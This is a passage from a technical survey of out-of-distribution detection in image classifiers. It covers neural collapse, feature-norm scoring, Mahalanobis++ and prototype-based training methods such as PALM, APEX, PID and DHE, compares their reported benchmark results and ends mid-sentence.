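Removing the reward for length can cause feature collapse. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) identifies two kinds of collapse in networks trained with LogitNorm and proposes an extended loss to prevent them.

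### Neural collapse makes lengths equal

Haas and colleagues explain the weakness of the norm in ordinary classifiers by neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. As training continues past the point where the network fits its training data, four things happen:

- The embeddings of each class shrink towards their class mean.
- The class means become equally long, measured from the average of all of them, and spread out at equal angles. They form the simplex that CIDER's dispersion loss also aims for.
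- Each class's weight vector lines up with its class mean.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

The second property implies that cross-entropy training pushes embeddings towards one common length. Haas and colleagues suggest that the network does this by producing embeddings of similar length for any input. Their ordinary ResNet-18 produced embeddings of about the same average length for CIFAR-10 images, house numbers, random noise and images with scrambled pixels.

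The fix takes two lines of code. During training, the network normalises each embedding before the final layer, so the lengths no longer need to become equal. At test time, the length before normalisation is the OOD score, and inputs with short embeddings count as out-of-distribution.

Haas and colleagues explain why length becomes informative using a property from *NormFace*. When the loss depends only on direction, its gradient is at right angles to the embedding, so each step lengthens the embedding slightly. For example, moving an embedding of length 10 sideways by 1 gives it a length of √101, or about 10.05. Normalisation keeps this growth from affecting the loss. Embeddings that move more during training should therefore end up longer, and in their experiments they did. Haas and colleagues think that images with common features move more because weight updates favour features shared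 by many images, but they did not test this cause directly.

Scott and colleagues had seen a related pattern on the CIFAR datasets, where the norm predicted errors better after cosine training than after ordinary training. The table gives the AUROC in percent with the norm as the score, first for ordinary training and then for normalised training.

| Network | Training data | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
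| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 77.8 / 97.4 | 81.0 / 88.7 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 85.8 / 98.6 | 77.7 / 90.4 |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 65.7 / 85.4 | 63.5 / 62.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Tiny ImageNet | 68.5 / 85.9 | 66.2 / 64.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the normalised networks needed 60 epochs (ResNet-18) or 100 (ResNet-50), compared with 350 for the ordinary ones. The eight-point gain in the table is over the norm of an ordinary network, which is a weak baseline. The normalised ResNet-18 averaged 89.9% across CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, while the softmax confidence of OpenOOD's ordinary ResNet-18 reached 88.0% on the same two near-OOD datasets. The training settings differ, but the gain over softmax confidence, the usual score, is probably closer to two points. When the networks were trained on Tiny ImageNet, normalisation helped only on house numbers.

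*T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2024) independently proposed the same combination of normalised training and unnormalised scoring. It reports that this substantially reduces the feature norms of all images, whereas Haas and colleagues saw the norms of ID images grow. Both results can be compatible with good detection, because detection depends on the gap between ID and OOD norms.

### Does collapse help or hurt detection?

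An earlier preprint from Haas and colleagues' group, *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), normalised the embeddings in both training and testing, which discarded their length, and scored images by a density with one Gaussian per class. After 60 epochs on CIFAR-10, normalisation reduced the ratio of within-class to between-class spread from 2.69 to 0.17. The mean AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images was 88.1%, compared with 82.4% for ordinary training of the same length and 87.5% after 350 epochs. Normalisation also made the results more reliable. On house numbers, the worst of 15 runs reached 92.4%, compared with 87.7% for the worst ordinary network after 350 epochs.

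Collapse and detection improved together over ordinary training as a whole, but the correlation disappeared after epoch 150. The evidence that collapse itself improves detection is therefore limited to the earlier epochs.

Later papers draw opposite conclusions from the work of Haas and colleagues. *NECO* (Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2024) cites it as evidence that collapsed networks detect OOD images better, and adds that OOD embeddings become more nearly orthogonal to ID ones as training proceeds. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites it for the view that collapse makes OOD images harder to separate and that normalisation partly offsets this.

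The two readings are compatible if one distinguishes direction from length. Collapsed directions leave more of the sphere empty, which can help a density score, while collapsed lengths remove the information in the norm. Normalised training speeds up the collapse of directions and prevents that of lengths. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, argue that collapse also gives ID embeddings larger norms, because spreading into a simplex requires enough length. Their detector therefore combines the norm with how well an embedding's direction matches the weight vector of its predicted class. This works only if OOD embeddings stay shorter, which Haas and colleagues' ordinary networks did not ensure.

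*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, an added loss that pulls features towards class centres, harms detection, and that normalised features with a Mahalanobis distance do better without CenterLoss. This supports the suspicion from the CIDER retests that making classes too compact can hurt detection.

### Why varying lengths mislead the Mahalanobis distance

The methods above all require training a new network, which is rarely practical for the largest models. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested whether normalising the features of already trained classifiers is enough. It modifies a detector that applies the Mahalanobis distance to the features just before the final layer. Unlike SSD, this detector measures the distance to the nearest class mean, using one covariance matrix for all classes.

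The score assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. In many dimensions, the first assumption restricts how much feature lengths can vary. For example, vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution in 1,024 dimensions have lengths of about 32, nearly all between 30 and 34. Müller and Hein examined SwinV2-B, an image classifier with 1,024 features, and found that its feature lengths varied far more than they would under the fitted distributions, both within and between classes.

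Unequal feature lengths also make the shared covariance fit poorly. For example, one class might have features about 10 long with a sideways spread of 1, and an equally common class might have features about 50 long with a spread of 5. The shared variance is the average of 1 and 25, or 13, which gives a spread of 3.6. An OOD image 4 units to the side of the first class is four of that class's own spreads away but only 1.1 shared spreads away, so the detector is likely to accept it as in-distribution. Dividing each feature vector by its length gives both classes a spread of about 0.1, so one covariance fits both.

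In SwinV2-B, features with small norms got small distances whether the image was ID or OOD. Müller and Hein confirmed this by rescaling only the OOD features. The detector caught every OOD image when they doubled the features' length and accepted every one as ID when they halved it. It also accepted a vector of zeros, which has no direction.

Feature length also explains some failures on very easy images. Black or single-coloured pictures activate the network weakly and so produce short features. The ordinary Mahalanobis detector failed 10 of 17 tests on such synthetic images with SwinV2-B, and 14 with a classifier pretrained with CLIP, a method that learns to match images with captions. When the features were normalised, it passed all 17 tests with both models.

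Mahalanobis++ normalises all training features, computes the means and covariance from them, and normalises each test feature before scoring it. The covariance still allows a different spread in every direction, so the result is not a vMF density. In SwinV2-B, normalisation brought the class variances closer to the shared variance (a measure of their deviation fell from 0.26 to 0.12) and made the feature distribution closer to Gaussian. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) gives a similar reason for normalising before fitting a more flexible density. A perfect image of a cat may have an unusually long feature vector, and a density model would then wrongly score the image as unfamiliar.

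### Results on 44 finished classifiers

Müller and Hein tested 44 public ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and models with CLIP pretraining. The table gives the average FPR95 over five OpenOOD datasets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images.

| Classifier | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 44 | 52.7 | 42.5 | 34.9 |
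| SwinV2-B | 43.4 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ViT-B, CLIP pretraining | 42.2 | 43.2 | 28.1 |
| ViT-H, CLIP pretraining | 32.0 | 27.1 | 22.0 |
| ViT, SigLIP pretraining | 45.5 | 28.8 | 24.5 |
| EVA02-L | 27.0 | 19.7 | 17.7 |
| ViT-B, "augreg" training | 46.5 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50, SupCon | 54.0 | 95.5 | 44.5 |

Normalising feature length improved the Mahalanobis detector on 41 of the 44 classifiers. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers with "augreg" training, a carefully tuned mix of image alterations and regularisation. Their feature norms already varied little, so normalisation had no mismatch to correct.

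Average FPR95 fell by 9.6 points on near-OOD images and 6.1 points on far-OOD images. On near-OOD images, Mahalanobis++ averaged 52.9%, compared with 65.6% for softmax confidence and 69.5% for the nearest-neighbour score, which also normalises features. CIDER's weakness on near-OOD images therefore does not apply to all methods that use feature directions or distances.

Many of the best classifiers had been pretrained on about 21,000 ImageNet categories, which may include some of the objects in the OOD tests. But normalisation also helped classifiers without this pretraining. It lowered FPR95 from 46.3% to 37.5% for a ConvNeXtV2-B without the pretraining, and from 25.0% to 21.0% for a version with it.

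Pretraining mattered more than normalisation when CIFAR-100 was the ID data. Mahalanobis++ reduced the FPR95 of a ResNet-18 from 79.5% to 72.9%, and that of a small pretrained vision transformer from 25.5% to 18.6%. None of the 44 ImageNet classifiers was a DINO model, so the gains on CLIP models do not show how much DINO features would benefit from normalisation.

### Is special training still worthwhile?

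Mahalanobis++ shows that much of the benefit of hyperspherical embeddings is available without hyperspherical training. Comparing the two ResNet-50 networks gives a rough idea of what such training adds. SupCon normalises feature vectors during training, so nothing in training made their lengths before normalisation fit a Gaussian model, and the ordinary Mahalanobis detector failed almost completely on the SupCon network. The next table gives the FPR95 separately for near-OOD and far-OOD images.

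| Network and score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 75.5 | 32.2 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, Mahalanobis++ | 65.4 | 43.0 |
| SupCon ResNet-50, Mahalanobis++ | 71.3 | 26.6 |

With normalised scoring, the SupCon network was much better than the ordinary network on far-OOD images and worse on near-OOD images, the same pattern CIDER showed in OpenOOD. The networks may differ in other training details, so the loss is not the only possible cause. On the ordinary network, normalisation improved near-OOD detection and worsened far-OOD detection, which suggests that feature length had helped the detector flag textures and other very different images.

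### Combining direction and length

A detector can also compute a distance and a length separately and then combine them. Park and colleagues divided the nearest-neighbour distance by NAN, so an image with a long, selective feature vector counts as more familiar. On ImageNet, with a network trained by SupCon, this raised the average AUROC from 90.3% to 93.0%. NAN alone averaged 92.3%, but it did worse than nearest neighbours on texture images, with 88.1% compared with 94.2%. SSD, a Mahalanobis score, reached 97.0% on those images.

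A 2024 contrastive learning method models certainty separately from direction by giving each image an explicit concentration, κ. This κ measures how corrupted the image is. Like the per-image κ of Scott and colleagues, it does not directly indicate whether the image is OOD.

Using feature length as evidence of familiarity is riskier with ordinary pretrained classifiers. Müller and Hein found that natural OOD images often had longer features than ID images, the opposite of the pattern Park and colleagues explain, while noise images tended to have shorter ones. Dropping the length is safer for such networks, especially if ID norms vary widely between classes, which a developer can check without OOD images. Keeping the length has worked best on small datasets, after contrastive training or training with normalised features.

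It is harder to check in advance whether unfamiliar images will have short features. In *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) scramble training images to make artificial OOD images, then choose the part of the network whose norm best separates these from the originals. Haas and colleagues note that the method works well on far-OOD images but not on near-OOD ones. Scrambled images look more like noise than like photographs of unknown objects, so a network can give them short features and still give long ones to a photograph of an unfamiliar animal.

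## Several prototypes per class, and prototypes fixed in advance, 2024–2026

CIDER gives each class one prototype, which moves during training as the embeddings move. PALM (2024) instead gives each class several prototypes, so that the embeddings of different kinds of dog, for example, can cluster in different places. DHE (2025) keeps one prototype per class, but spreads the prototypes as far apart as possible before training and then keeps them fixed.

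### The objection to a single prototype

Suppose a network places two equally common groups of dogs 60 degrees apart on the sphere. A single prototype for the class would point in their average direction, 30 degrees from each group, where there are no dogs. A fox that shares features with both groups may land exactly at that prototype, and a detector that measures distance to it would rate the fox as more familiar than any dog. With one prototype per group, the fox would be 30 degrees from the nearest prototype, and the dogs would be much closer to theirs.

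Training with a single prototype pulls the two groups together but loses the features that tell them apart, and it may still leave some images far from the prototype. Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the cosine between CIFAR-100 images and their nearest CIDER prototype and found some values near zero. Their method, PALM, left far fewer images with such low values. Part of that difference comes from PALM having 600 prototypes to CIDER's 100, since the nearest of 600 points is usually closer than the nearest of 100.

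The fox example applies directly only to detectors that use prototypes at test time. CIDER and PALM score images by nearest neighbours or the Mahalanobis distance, so extra prototypes can help them only by changing how training arranges the embeddings.

Classification results give the objection little support. *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) tried several prototypes per class on CIFAR-10, where "dog" might contain separate clusters for different breeds. Using four prototypes per class raised a convolutional network's accuracy by 0.4 points, but a simpler network got steadily worse as the number grew, and the paper settled on one prototype per class. It did not test OOD detection, which may benefit from detail that classification does not need.

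### PALM's mixture of von Mises-Fisher distributions

PALM models each class c as a mixture of K vMF distributions, by default six, with one prototype p_(c,k) at the centre of each:

p(z | c) = Σ_k w_(c,k) Z_d(κ) exp(κ p_(c,k) · z)

The weight w_(c,k) says how strongly the image belongs to prototype k. All the distributions share one κ, so the normaliser cancels in the class posterior:

P(c | z) = Σ_k w_(c,k) exp(p_(c,k) · z / τ) / Σ_j Σ_k w_(j,k) exp(p_(j,k) · z / τ)

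The main loss is −log P(y | z) for an image of class y. As in CIDER, minimising it maximises the likelihood of the labels, not of the embeddings.

Because the sum is inside the logarithm, an image's embedding can be close to just one prototype of its class. For example, a terrier image might have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to one dog prototype and 0.3 to another, with equal weights and τ = 0.1. The exponentials are 8,103 and 20, so the nearer prototype supplies more than 99% of the dog sum. The loss therefore pulls the embedding towards that prototype and hardly at all towards the other.

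### Sharing images among the prototypes

PALM divides the images of a class among six prototypes so that each prototype receives the same total weight within a batch. If each image were assigned to its nearest prototype instead, one prototype could receive the whole class and leave the other five unused. To compute the weights, PALM starts from exp(p_k · z / 0.05) for every pair of image and prototype, then runs three rounds of the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which alternately rescales the totals for the prototypes and the totals for the images.

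A small example with two images and two prototypes, A and B, shows the effect of full balancing.

| Image | Cosine with A | Cosine with B | Share given to A before balancing | Share given to A after balancing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.9 | 0.7 | 98% | 73% |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.7 | 88% | 27% |

Both images prefer A. Balancing sends most of the second image to B, because the second image gives up less similarity by moving.

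Dividing a class's images equally among its prototypes suits a class whose varieties are about equally common. There are also few images to divide, because a batch of 512, the size Lu and colleagues used for the competing contrastive methods, contains about five different images of each CIFAR-100 class, fewer than the six prototypes.

A final step keeps the five largest of the six weights and sets the smallest to zero. Lu and colleagues motivate it by reciprocal neighbours, because a prototype may be fairly close to an image yet mainly represent another, tighter group. They use this simple rule in place of a full neighbour analysis. Detection improved as they kept more weights, up to five, so their experiments give little evidence that restricting images to a few close prototypes matters. Soft weights did work better than assigning each image to a single prototype.

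### Slow prototypes and a second loss

After each batch, every prototype moves slightly towards the images assigned to it:

p_k becomes α p_k + (1 − α) Σ_i w_(i,k) z_i, rescaled to length one, with α = 0.999

The second loss, the prototype contrastive loss, acts on the prototypes alone. For each prototype it takes

−log [ Σ_same exp(p · p′ / 0.5) / Σ_other exp(p · p′ / 0.5) ]

where the upper sum covers the other prototypes of the same class and the lower sum covers prototypes of other classes. Lowering this loss pushes classes apart, as CIDER's dispersion loss does. It also pulls the prototypes of one class together, which works against the variety they are meant to capture. If all six coincided, the class would be back to a single prototype.

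This loss can train the network only through the newest batch, which supplies roughly a thousandth of each prototype, so its effect should be small. Removing it lowered the average AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 93.8% to 92.4% and raised FPR95 from 28.0% to 33.8%. Across three runs of PALM, the standard deviations were 1.1 points for AUROC and 3.9 for FPR95, so chance could explain much of the change.

### The gain over CIDER

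Lu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 and used the same type of network, training length and OOD datasets as Ming and colleagues. The table gives averages in percent.

| Training | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SupCon (KNN+) | Nearest neighbours | 60.2 | 86.1 |
| CIDER | Nearest neighbours | 40.9 | 89.3 |
| PALM | Nearest neighbours | 30.2 | 92.1 |
| SupCon (SSD+) | Mahalanobis | 67.2 | 85.9 |
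| PALM | Mahalanobis | 28.0 | 93.8 |

The main result is the last one, an AUROC of 93.82%, 4.5 points above CIDER. When both methods use the same nearest-neighbour score, the lead is 2.8 points, so over a third of the difference comes from changing the score. The comparison does not understate CIDER's performance, since its FPR95 here is six points better than in its own paper.

PALM averaged an AUROC of 93.0% over three runs, compared with 87.6% for the three CIDER runs that Ming and colleagues reported. That gap is about five times the variation between runs. On Places365, CIDER's weak point, PALM averaged 83.0%, compared with CIDER's 73.0%.

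PALM brought no clear improvement on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 97.6%, against 97.3% for CIDER, but its FPR95 was worse, at 15.0% against 13.0%. These results fit poorly with the argument that extra prototypes help by capturing variety within a class. CIFAR-10 has broad classes such as dog and bird, while CIFAR-100 has narrower ones such as leopard and tulip, so by that argument CIFAR-10 should gain more. There was less room for improvement on CIFAR-10, but that doesn't explain the higher FPR95.

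### The number of prototypes and the temperature

Lu and colleagues varied the number of prototypes per class on CIFAR-100 and found that detection improved as the number rose from one. This is the most direct evidence that using several prototypes helps, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

The temperature mattered at least as much. PALM's AUROC of 93.8% at τ = 0.1 fell to 87.5% at 0.05, 84.7% at 0.2 and 75.2% at 0.3. Halving or doubling τ was enough to put PALM below CIDER. Drawing the prototypes' random starting positions from a normal instead of a uniform distribution gave 92.8%, a drop no larger than the variation between runs.

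PALM is cheap to train. An epoch took 19.9 seconds, compared with 19.2 for SupCon and 23.7 for CIDER.

### Training PALM without labels

When trained without labels, PALM uses one set of prototypes for the whole dataset and distributes all images among them. It creates two altered views of each image and trains each view's embedding to match the prototype weights computed for the other view. This technique comes from SwAV, an earlier method for learning without labels. The embeddings of similar-looking images can then gather around the same prototype.

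When trained on CIFAR-100 without labels, PALM had an average AUROC of 88.1% and an FPR95 of 43.4%. CSI had 86.1% and 53.6%, and takes about four times as much computation. PALM's AUROC without labels is as high as the average of CIDER's three runs with labels. PALM was again weak on Places365, where it wrongly accepted 86% of the images without labels, and CSI did no better.

### Infinitely many prototypes

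*Distributional Prototype Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that any finite number of prototypes misses some of the variation within a class. Its method, DPL, replaces the prototypes with a continuous distribution for each class, as if the class had infinitely many. The paper theoretically analyzes two versions of the training objective and chooses the one that converges more stably.

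Averaging over infinitely many prototypes sounds expensive, but DPL draws them from Gaussian distributions, for which the average has a closed form. If a prototype p has mean m and covariance Σ, then

E[ exp(p · z / τ) ] = exp( m · z / τ + zᵀ Σ z / (2τ²) )

The second term rewards an embedding for pointing in a direction along which the class varies a lot. If the dogs in a class differ mainly in coat length, this term could allow for that variation without allowing for every other kind of difference. Unlike Scott and colleagues' vMF loss, DPL computes its average without random sampling.

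Peng, Lu and colleagues report new best results in several OOD settings. The papers on the two 2026 methods described next cite DPL but leave it out of their comparisons, so DPL is hard to compare with PALM.

### A different number for each class

In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object to giving every class the same number of prototypes, because images of apples vary less than images of lions. They retrained PALM on CIFAR-100 and found that 55 of its 600 prototypes were nearly identical to a prototype of another class (cosine similarity above 0.99). These overlaps occurred between similar classes, such as leopard and tiger, rose and tulip, or bus and train.

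Their method, APEX, chooses the number before training. It passes the training images through DINOv2 and fits Gaussian mixtures of different sizes to each class. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) then picks a size by weighing the fit against the number of parameters:

BIC = N · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L)

Here N is the number of parameters, n the number of images in the class and L the likelihood. APEX chooses the number of clusters that gives the lowest value. With 500 images per class, an extra cluster has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 3.1 for every parameter it adds. DINOv2 was trained on a huge collection of outside images, so APEX has information that PALM lacks, but it uses this information only to set the number of prototypes.

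The next table gives results for several ways of choosing the numbers, with AUROC and FPR95 in percent.

| Prototypes per class | Colliding prototypes | FPR95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six for every class (PALM) | 55 | 33.4 | 92.5 |
| Random numbers | 25 | 32.7 | 91.8 |
| BIC numbers, shuffled among the classes | 18 | 30.8 | 92.4 |
| BIC numbers | 0 | 30.1 | 92.6 |

Giving each class a random number of prototypes more than halved the collisions but lowered AUROC, so collisions are a poor guide to detection. Shuffling the numbers chosen by BIC among the classes, so that apples get the number meant for lions, lowered AUROC by only 0.2 points and raised FPR95 by only 0.7, less than the variation between runs. Peng, Zhou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the correct number of prototypes for each class is the cornerstone of the method.

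APEX's second part changes the score. It rates each prototype by its average cosine to its own images plus its distance from the nearest prototype of another class. It combines a class's ratings into a confidence through a logarithm of summed exponentials, then divides the Mahalanobis distance to that class by one plus half the confidence. Higher ratings and more prototypes both raise the confidence, so a class with more prototypes gets shorter distances even if each prototype is no better. The new score raised AUROC from 92.6% to 92.9%.

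The averages in the paper do not match its results on the individual datasets, which average 93.9% for the full method and 93.7% with BIC numbers alone. Either way, APEX is level with the PALM results Lu and colleagues published (93.8% in the main result, 93.0% over three runs), and its reported lead depends on comparing it with a rerun of PALM that scored lower.

### Prototypes that appear and disappear during training

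Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, also object to a fixed number, but adjust it while the network learns. Their method, PID, keeps PALM's losses and assignment and adds two rules:

- **Birth.** If the images assigned to a prototype vary more than twice as much as the average for that class, PID splits the prototype in two along the direction of greatest variation.
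- **Death.** PID divides a prototype's distance to the nearest prototype of another class by its distance to the nearest one of its own class, using one minus the cosine as the distance. It removes the prototype if the ratio is below 2.5.

Training lasts 500 epochs, with births between epochs 200 and 250 and deaths between 250 and 300. PID waits five epochs after each change so that the network can adjust.

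The death rule can remove prototypes that capture variety within a class. An unusual breed of dog might have a prototype 90 degrees from every other class and 60 degrees from the other dogs. Its ratio is 1.0/0.5, or 2, so PID deletes it. PID keeps two nearly identical dog prototypes because their ratio is very high.

On CIFAR-100 the number of prototypes rose to 726 and then fell to 168, an average of 1.7 per class. If every class kept at least one, at least 32 of the 100 classes ended with exactly one. PID nevertheless had the best average results of these methods, with an AUROC of 93.9% and an FPR95 of 25.3%, compared with 92.5% and 33.4% for the same PALM rerun that APEX used. Against PALM's own three-run averages (93.0% and 31.3%), PID's lead in AUROC is within chance variation, while its lead in FPR95 is less likely to be due to chance.

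However, that lead is sensitive to the birth threshold, the factor by which a prototype's variation must exceed the class average. The table shows the results Peng, Yu and colleagues got with different thresholds.

| Birth threshold | FPR95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 | 33.4 | 91.8 |
| 1.9 | 36.7 | 91.7 |
| 2.0 | 25.3 | 93.9 |
| 2.1 | 38.6 | 90.5 |
| 2.2 | 42.2 | 89.5 |

Only a threshold of exactly 2.0 beats the PALM rerun. Values near a real optimum would normally perform almost as well, and a developer without the OOD test images would have no way of finding this one. Peng, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold needs precise tuning. Results were also very sensitive to the waiting period, but much less so to the death threshold.

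Switching off both rules gave an FPR95 of 43.0%, ten points worse than the PALM rerun, although PALM also has a fixed number of prototypes. Part of the improvement from birth and death therefore only offsets a weaker baseline.

### Prototypes spread out before training

Zou and colleagues' Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding (DHE) fixes the positions of its prototypes before training the network, because CIDER's prototypes may not reach the maximum separation.

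1. It averages the embeddings of each class to get a starting position for its prototype.
2. It moves the prototypes by gradient descent on the angular spread loss, with no network training involved.
3. It freezes the prototypes and trains the network with the same loss on scaled cosines that CIDER uses for compactness.

For C classes the angular spread loss is

L = (1/C) Σ_i log [ (1/(C−1)) Σ_(j≠i) exp( (μ_i · μ_j + 1/(C−1))² / τ ) ]

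The inner bracket is zero when two prototypes have a cosine of −1/(C−1), the value for every pair in a regular simplex. The loss penalises a pair for being too far apart as well as too close. It reaches its minimum of zero only when the prototypes form a regular simplex.

Once the prototypes are frozen, DHE is a cosine classifier with fixed class weights. In a simplex, all pairs of classes are equally far apart, so cat is as far from dog as from truck. Kasarla and colleagues' hyperbolic method also fixes its prototypes in advance, but it places related classes close together.

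Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Prototypical Outlier Proxy*, also freeze the classifier, but add fixed vectors that stand in for outliers. Their loss penalises more serious mistakes more heavily. They report an average FPR95 6.3 points below the next best method on CIFAR-100 and 7.7 points below on CIFAR-10.

### What the theory behind DHE proves

The bound on the separation of prototypes is proven, as is the result that prototypes with zero loss form a regular simplex. Zou and colleagues also claim that gradient descent is guaranteed to reach zero loss, because minimising the loss amounts to minimising a quadratic function. The loss is built on squares of the cosines, but the cosines depend on one another through the prototypes and cannot be chosen freely, so this argument doesn't rule out getting stuck at a higher loss. This is harmless in practice because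 a developer can check whether the loss has reached zero, or construct the simplex directly by taking C coordinate axes, subtracting their average and rescaling. With three classes, this gives directions 120 degrees apart.

The theorem that ties the false positive rate to the ratio of distances within and between classes is less useful than it looks, because it describes a far more lenient detector than the one in the experiments. It assumes a threshold set at the mean ID score minus σ/√α, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and α is the share of ID images that the detector may reject. For α = 5%, this threshold lies 4.5 standard deviations below the mean, whereas the usual FPR95 threshold would lie only 1.6 below it if the scores were normally distributed.

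The theorem also doesn't predict the size of the gain. If CIDER's prototypes were 87.5 degrees apart on average, as they were on CIFAR-10, moving a hundred of them to a perfect simplex would increase the average distance by about 3%. By the theorem, this would lower an FPR95 of 48.9% to 47.6%, but Zou and colleagues measured 43.5%. If the rest of the improvement is real, it must have another cause, perhaps tighter classes, wider gaps between the most similar classes, or fixed targets.

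On CIFAR-100 with nearest-neighbour scoring, DHE lowered FPR95 by 5.4 points relative to CIDER but raised AUROC only from 87.4% to 87.8%. With the Mahalanobis distance, AUROC rose from 88.0% to 89.0%. Neither AUROC gain exceeds the variation between CIDER's runs in the original paper.

DHE also took 62% less time per epoch than CIDER, 50 seconds compared with 131. Most of this saving may come from the code used for CIDER, since Zou and colleagues found that CIDER took 2.6 times as long as SupCon, while Lu and colleagues found that it took only 1.2 times as long.

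### Several prototypes or fixed ones

Zou and colleagues cite PALM but leave it out of their tables, so the two approaches can only be compared indirectly, through CIDER. The table gives the change from CIDER, in points, that each paper measured on CIFAR-100 with nearest-neighbour scoring.

| Method | Change in FPR95 | Change in AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PALM | −10.6 | +2.8 |
| DHE | −5.4 | +0.4 |

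PALM improved more, and from a stronger CIDER baseline. Using several prototypes per class is therefore the better supported choice for far-OOD images, although a direct comparison under the same conditions could change this conclusion.

DHE's prototypes never move, and PALM's move so slowly that they are nearly fixed over many batches. Lu and colleagues found that slower prototypes improve OOD detection, although CIDER, whose dispersion loss depends on the newest images, had done better with faster ones on CIFAR-100. Stable prototypes may explain part of the gain in both PALM and DHE, regardless of how many prototypes each method uses.

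### Near-OOD images

Lu and colleagues report that PALM has the best average on four sets they class as near-OOD for CIFAR-100: resized Tiny ImageNet, LSUN-FIX, ImageNet-FIX and CIFAR-10. OpenOOD excludes the resized Tiny ImageNet because of its resizing artefacts. LSUN-FIX and ImageNet-FIX were made to avoid such artefacts. The table shows how the average AUROC changes without the resized images.

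| Method | All four sets | Without resized Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 72.3 | 72.1 | 76.3 |
| KNN+ | 79.0 | 77.1 | 75.9 |
| CIDER | 77.2 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| PALM, original | 81.8 | 77.3 | 72.3 |
| PALM, rerun for PID | 79.8 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| PID | 80.0 | 74.7 | 67.7 |

Nearly all of PALM's lead over KNN+ comes from the resized images. On CIFAR-10, which has new classes in the same kind of photograph, softmax confidence beats every other method in the table, and PID does worst. Peng, Yu and colleagues interpret PID's AUROC of 96% on the resized images as robustness to extreme changes of style and texture, but these images are just shrunken ordinary photographs. APEX averaged 81.0% over the four sets, above the PALM rerun and below the original PALM.

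On OpenOOD's datasets, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Lu and colleagues report a far-OOD AUROC of 93.0% for PALM, compared with 77.8% for softmax confidence. On near-OOD images, PALM reached 76.9%, better than CIDER's 73.1% but below softmax confidence at 80.3%. In a retest by Kasarla and colleagues, PALM scored slightly higher than a weaker softmax baseline. The near-OOD gain is clearer with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, where PALM reached 93.0%, CIDER 90.7% and softmax confidence 88.0%.

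Using more prototypes per class therefore recovers part of the performance CIDER loses on near-OOD images. Zou and colleagues' main experiments use only far-OOD images, so they don't show whether fixed prototypes help or hurt on the harder near-OOD images.

### ImageNet

The tests on larger photographs mostly use ImageNet-100. They use Ming and colleagues' fine-tuning procedure, applied here to a ResNet-50. The OOD images show scenes, textures, and plants and animals. The table gives averages in percent. The APEX figures come from the APEX paper, and the others come from Lu and colleagues.

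| Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSD+ | 32.35 | 92.60 |
| KNN+ | 37.85 | 92.72 |
| CIDER | 37.47 | 93.12 |
| PALM | 33.17 | 94.11 |
| APEX | 32.43 | 94.26 |

PALM's AUROC is one point above CIDER's, a much smaller lead than on CIFAR-100. SSD+, which has no prototypes, has the lowest FPR95, but the APEX paper omits it from its ImageNet comparison. In Zou and colleagues' version of this test, DHE had a higher AUROC than CIDER on all four OOD sets. With 200 ImageNet classes, Gong and colleagues report an FPR95 that is 5.4 points below the next best method's.

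With all thousand ImageNet classes, DHE would need a larger embedding, because a regular simplex would need at least 999 dimensions under the limit proved in *Beyond the Simplex* (2026). In the usual 128 dimensions, any set of more than 256 prototypes must include two less than 90 degrees apart. The prototypes could still be nearly at right angles on average, so the loss of separation may be slight, but the angular spread loss could no longer reach zero and the prototypes would no longer be guaranteed to be equally far apart. PALM has no such limit, but with six prototypes per class it would have to maintain 6,000, and a batch of 512 images would include none from most classes to update their prototypes.

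## von Mises-Fisher densities as scores and as sources of artificial outliers, 2024–2026

CIDER and PALM use a von Mises-Fisher (vMF) model only in training. Three later methods use the vMF formulas in other ways. INK scores images by the density of the whole vMF mixture, HamOS uses a vMF density when generating artificial outliers for training, and MARVEL builds a classifier from the distribution's normalising factor.

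### A score equal to the mixture likelihood

Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, train a network with the same loss that CIDER uses for compactness, but without the dispersion loss. Their OOD score, which they call intrinsic likelihood (INK), is

S(z) = τ log Σ_j exp(μ_j · z / τ)

The sum is the softmax denominator from the first section, which is proportional to the density p(z) of the vMF mixture if the C classes are equally common and share one κ = 1/τ. Multiplying the sum by Z_d(κ)/C gives p(z) itself, so

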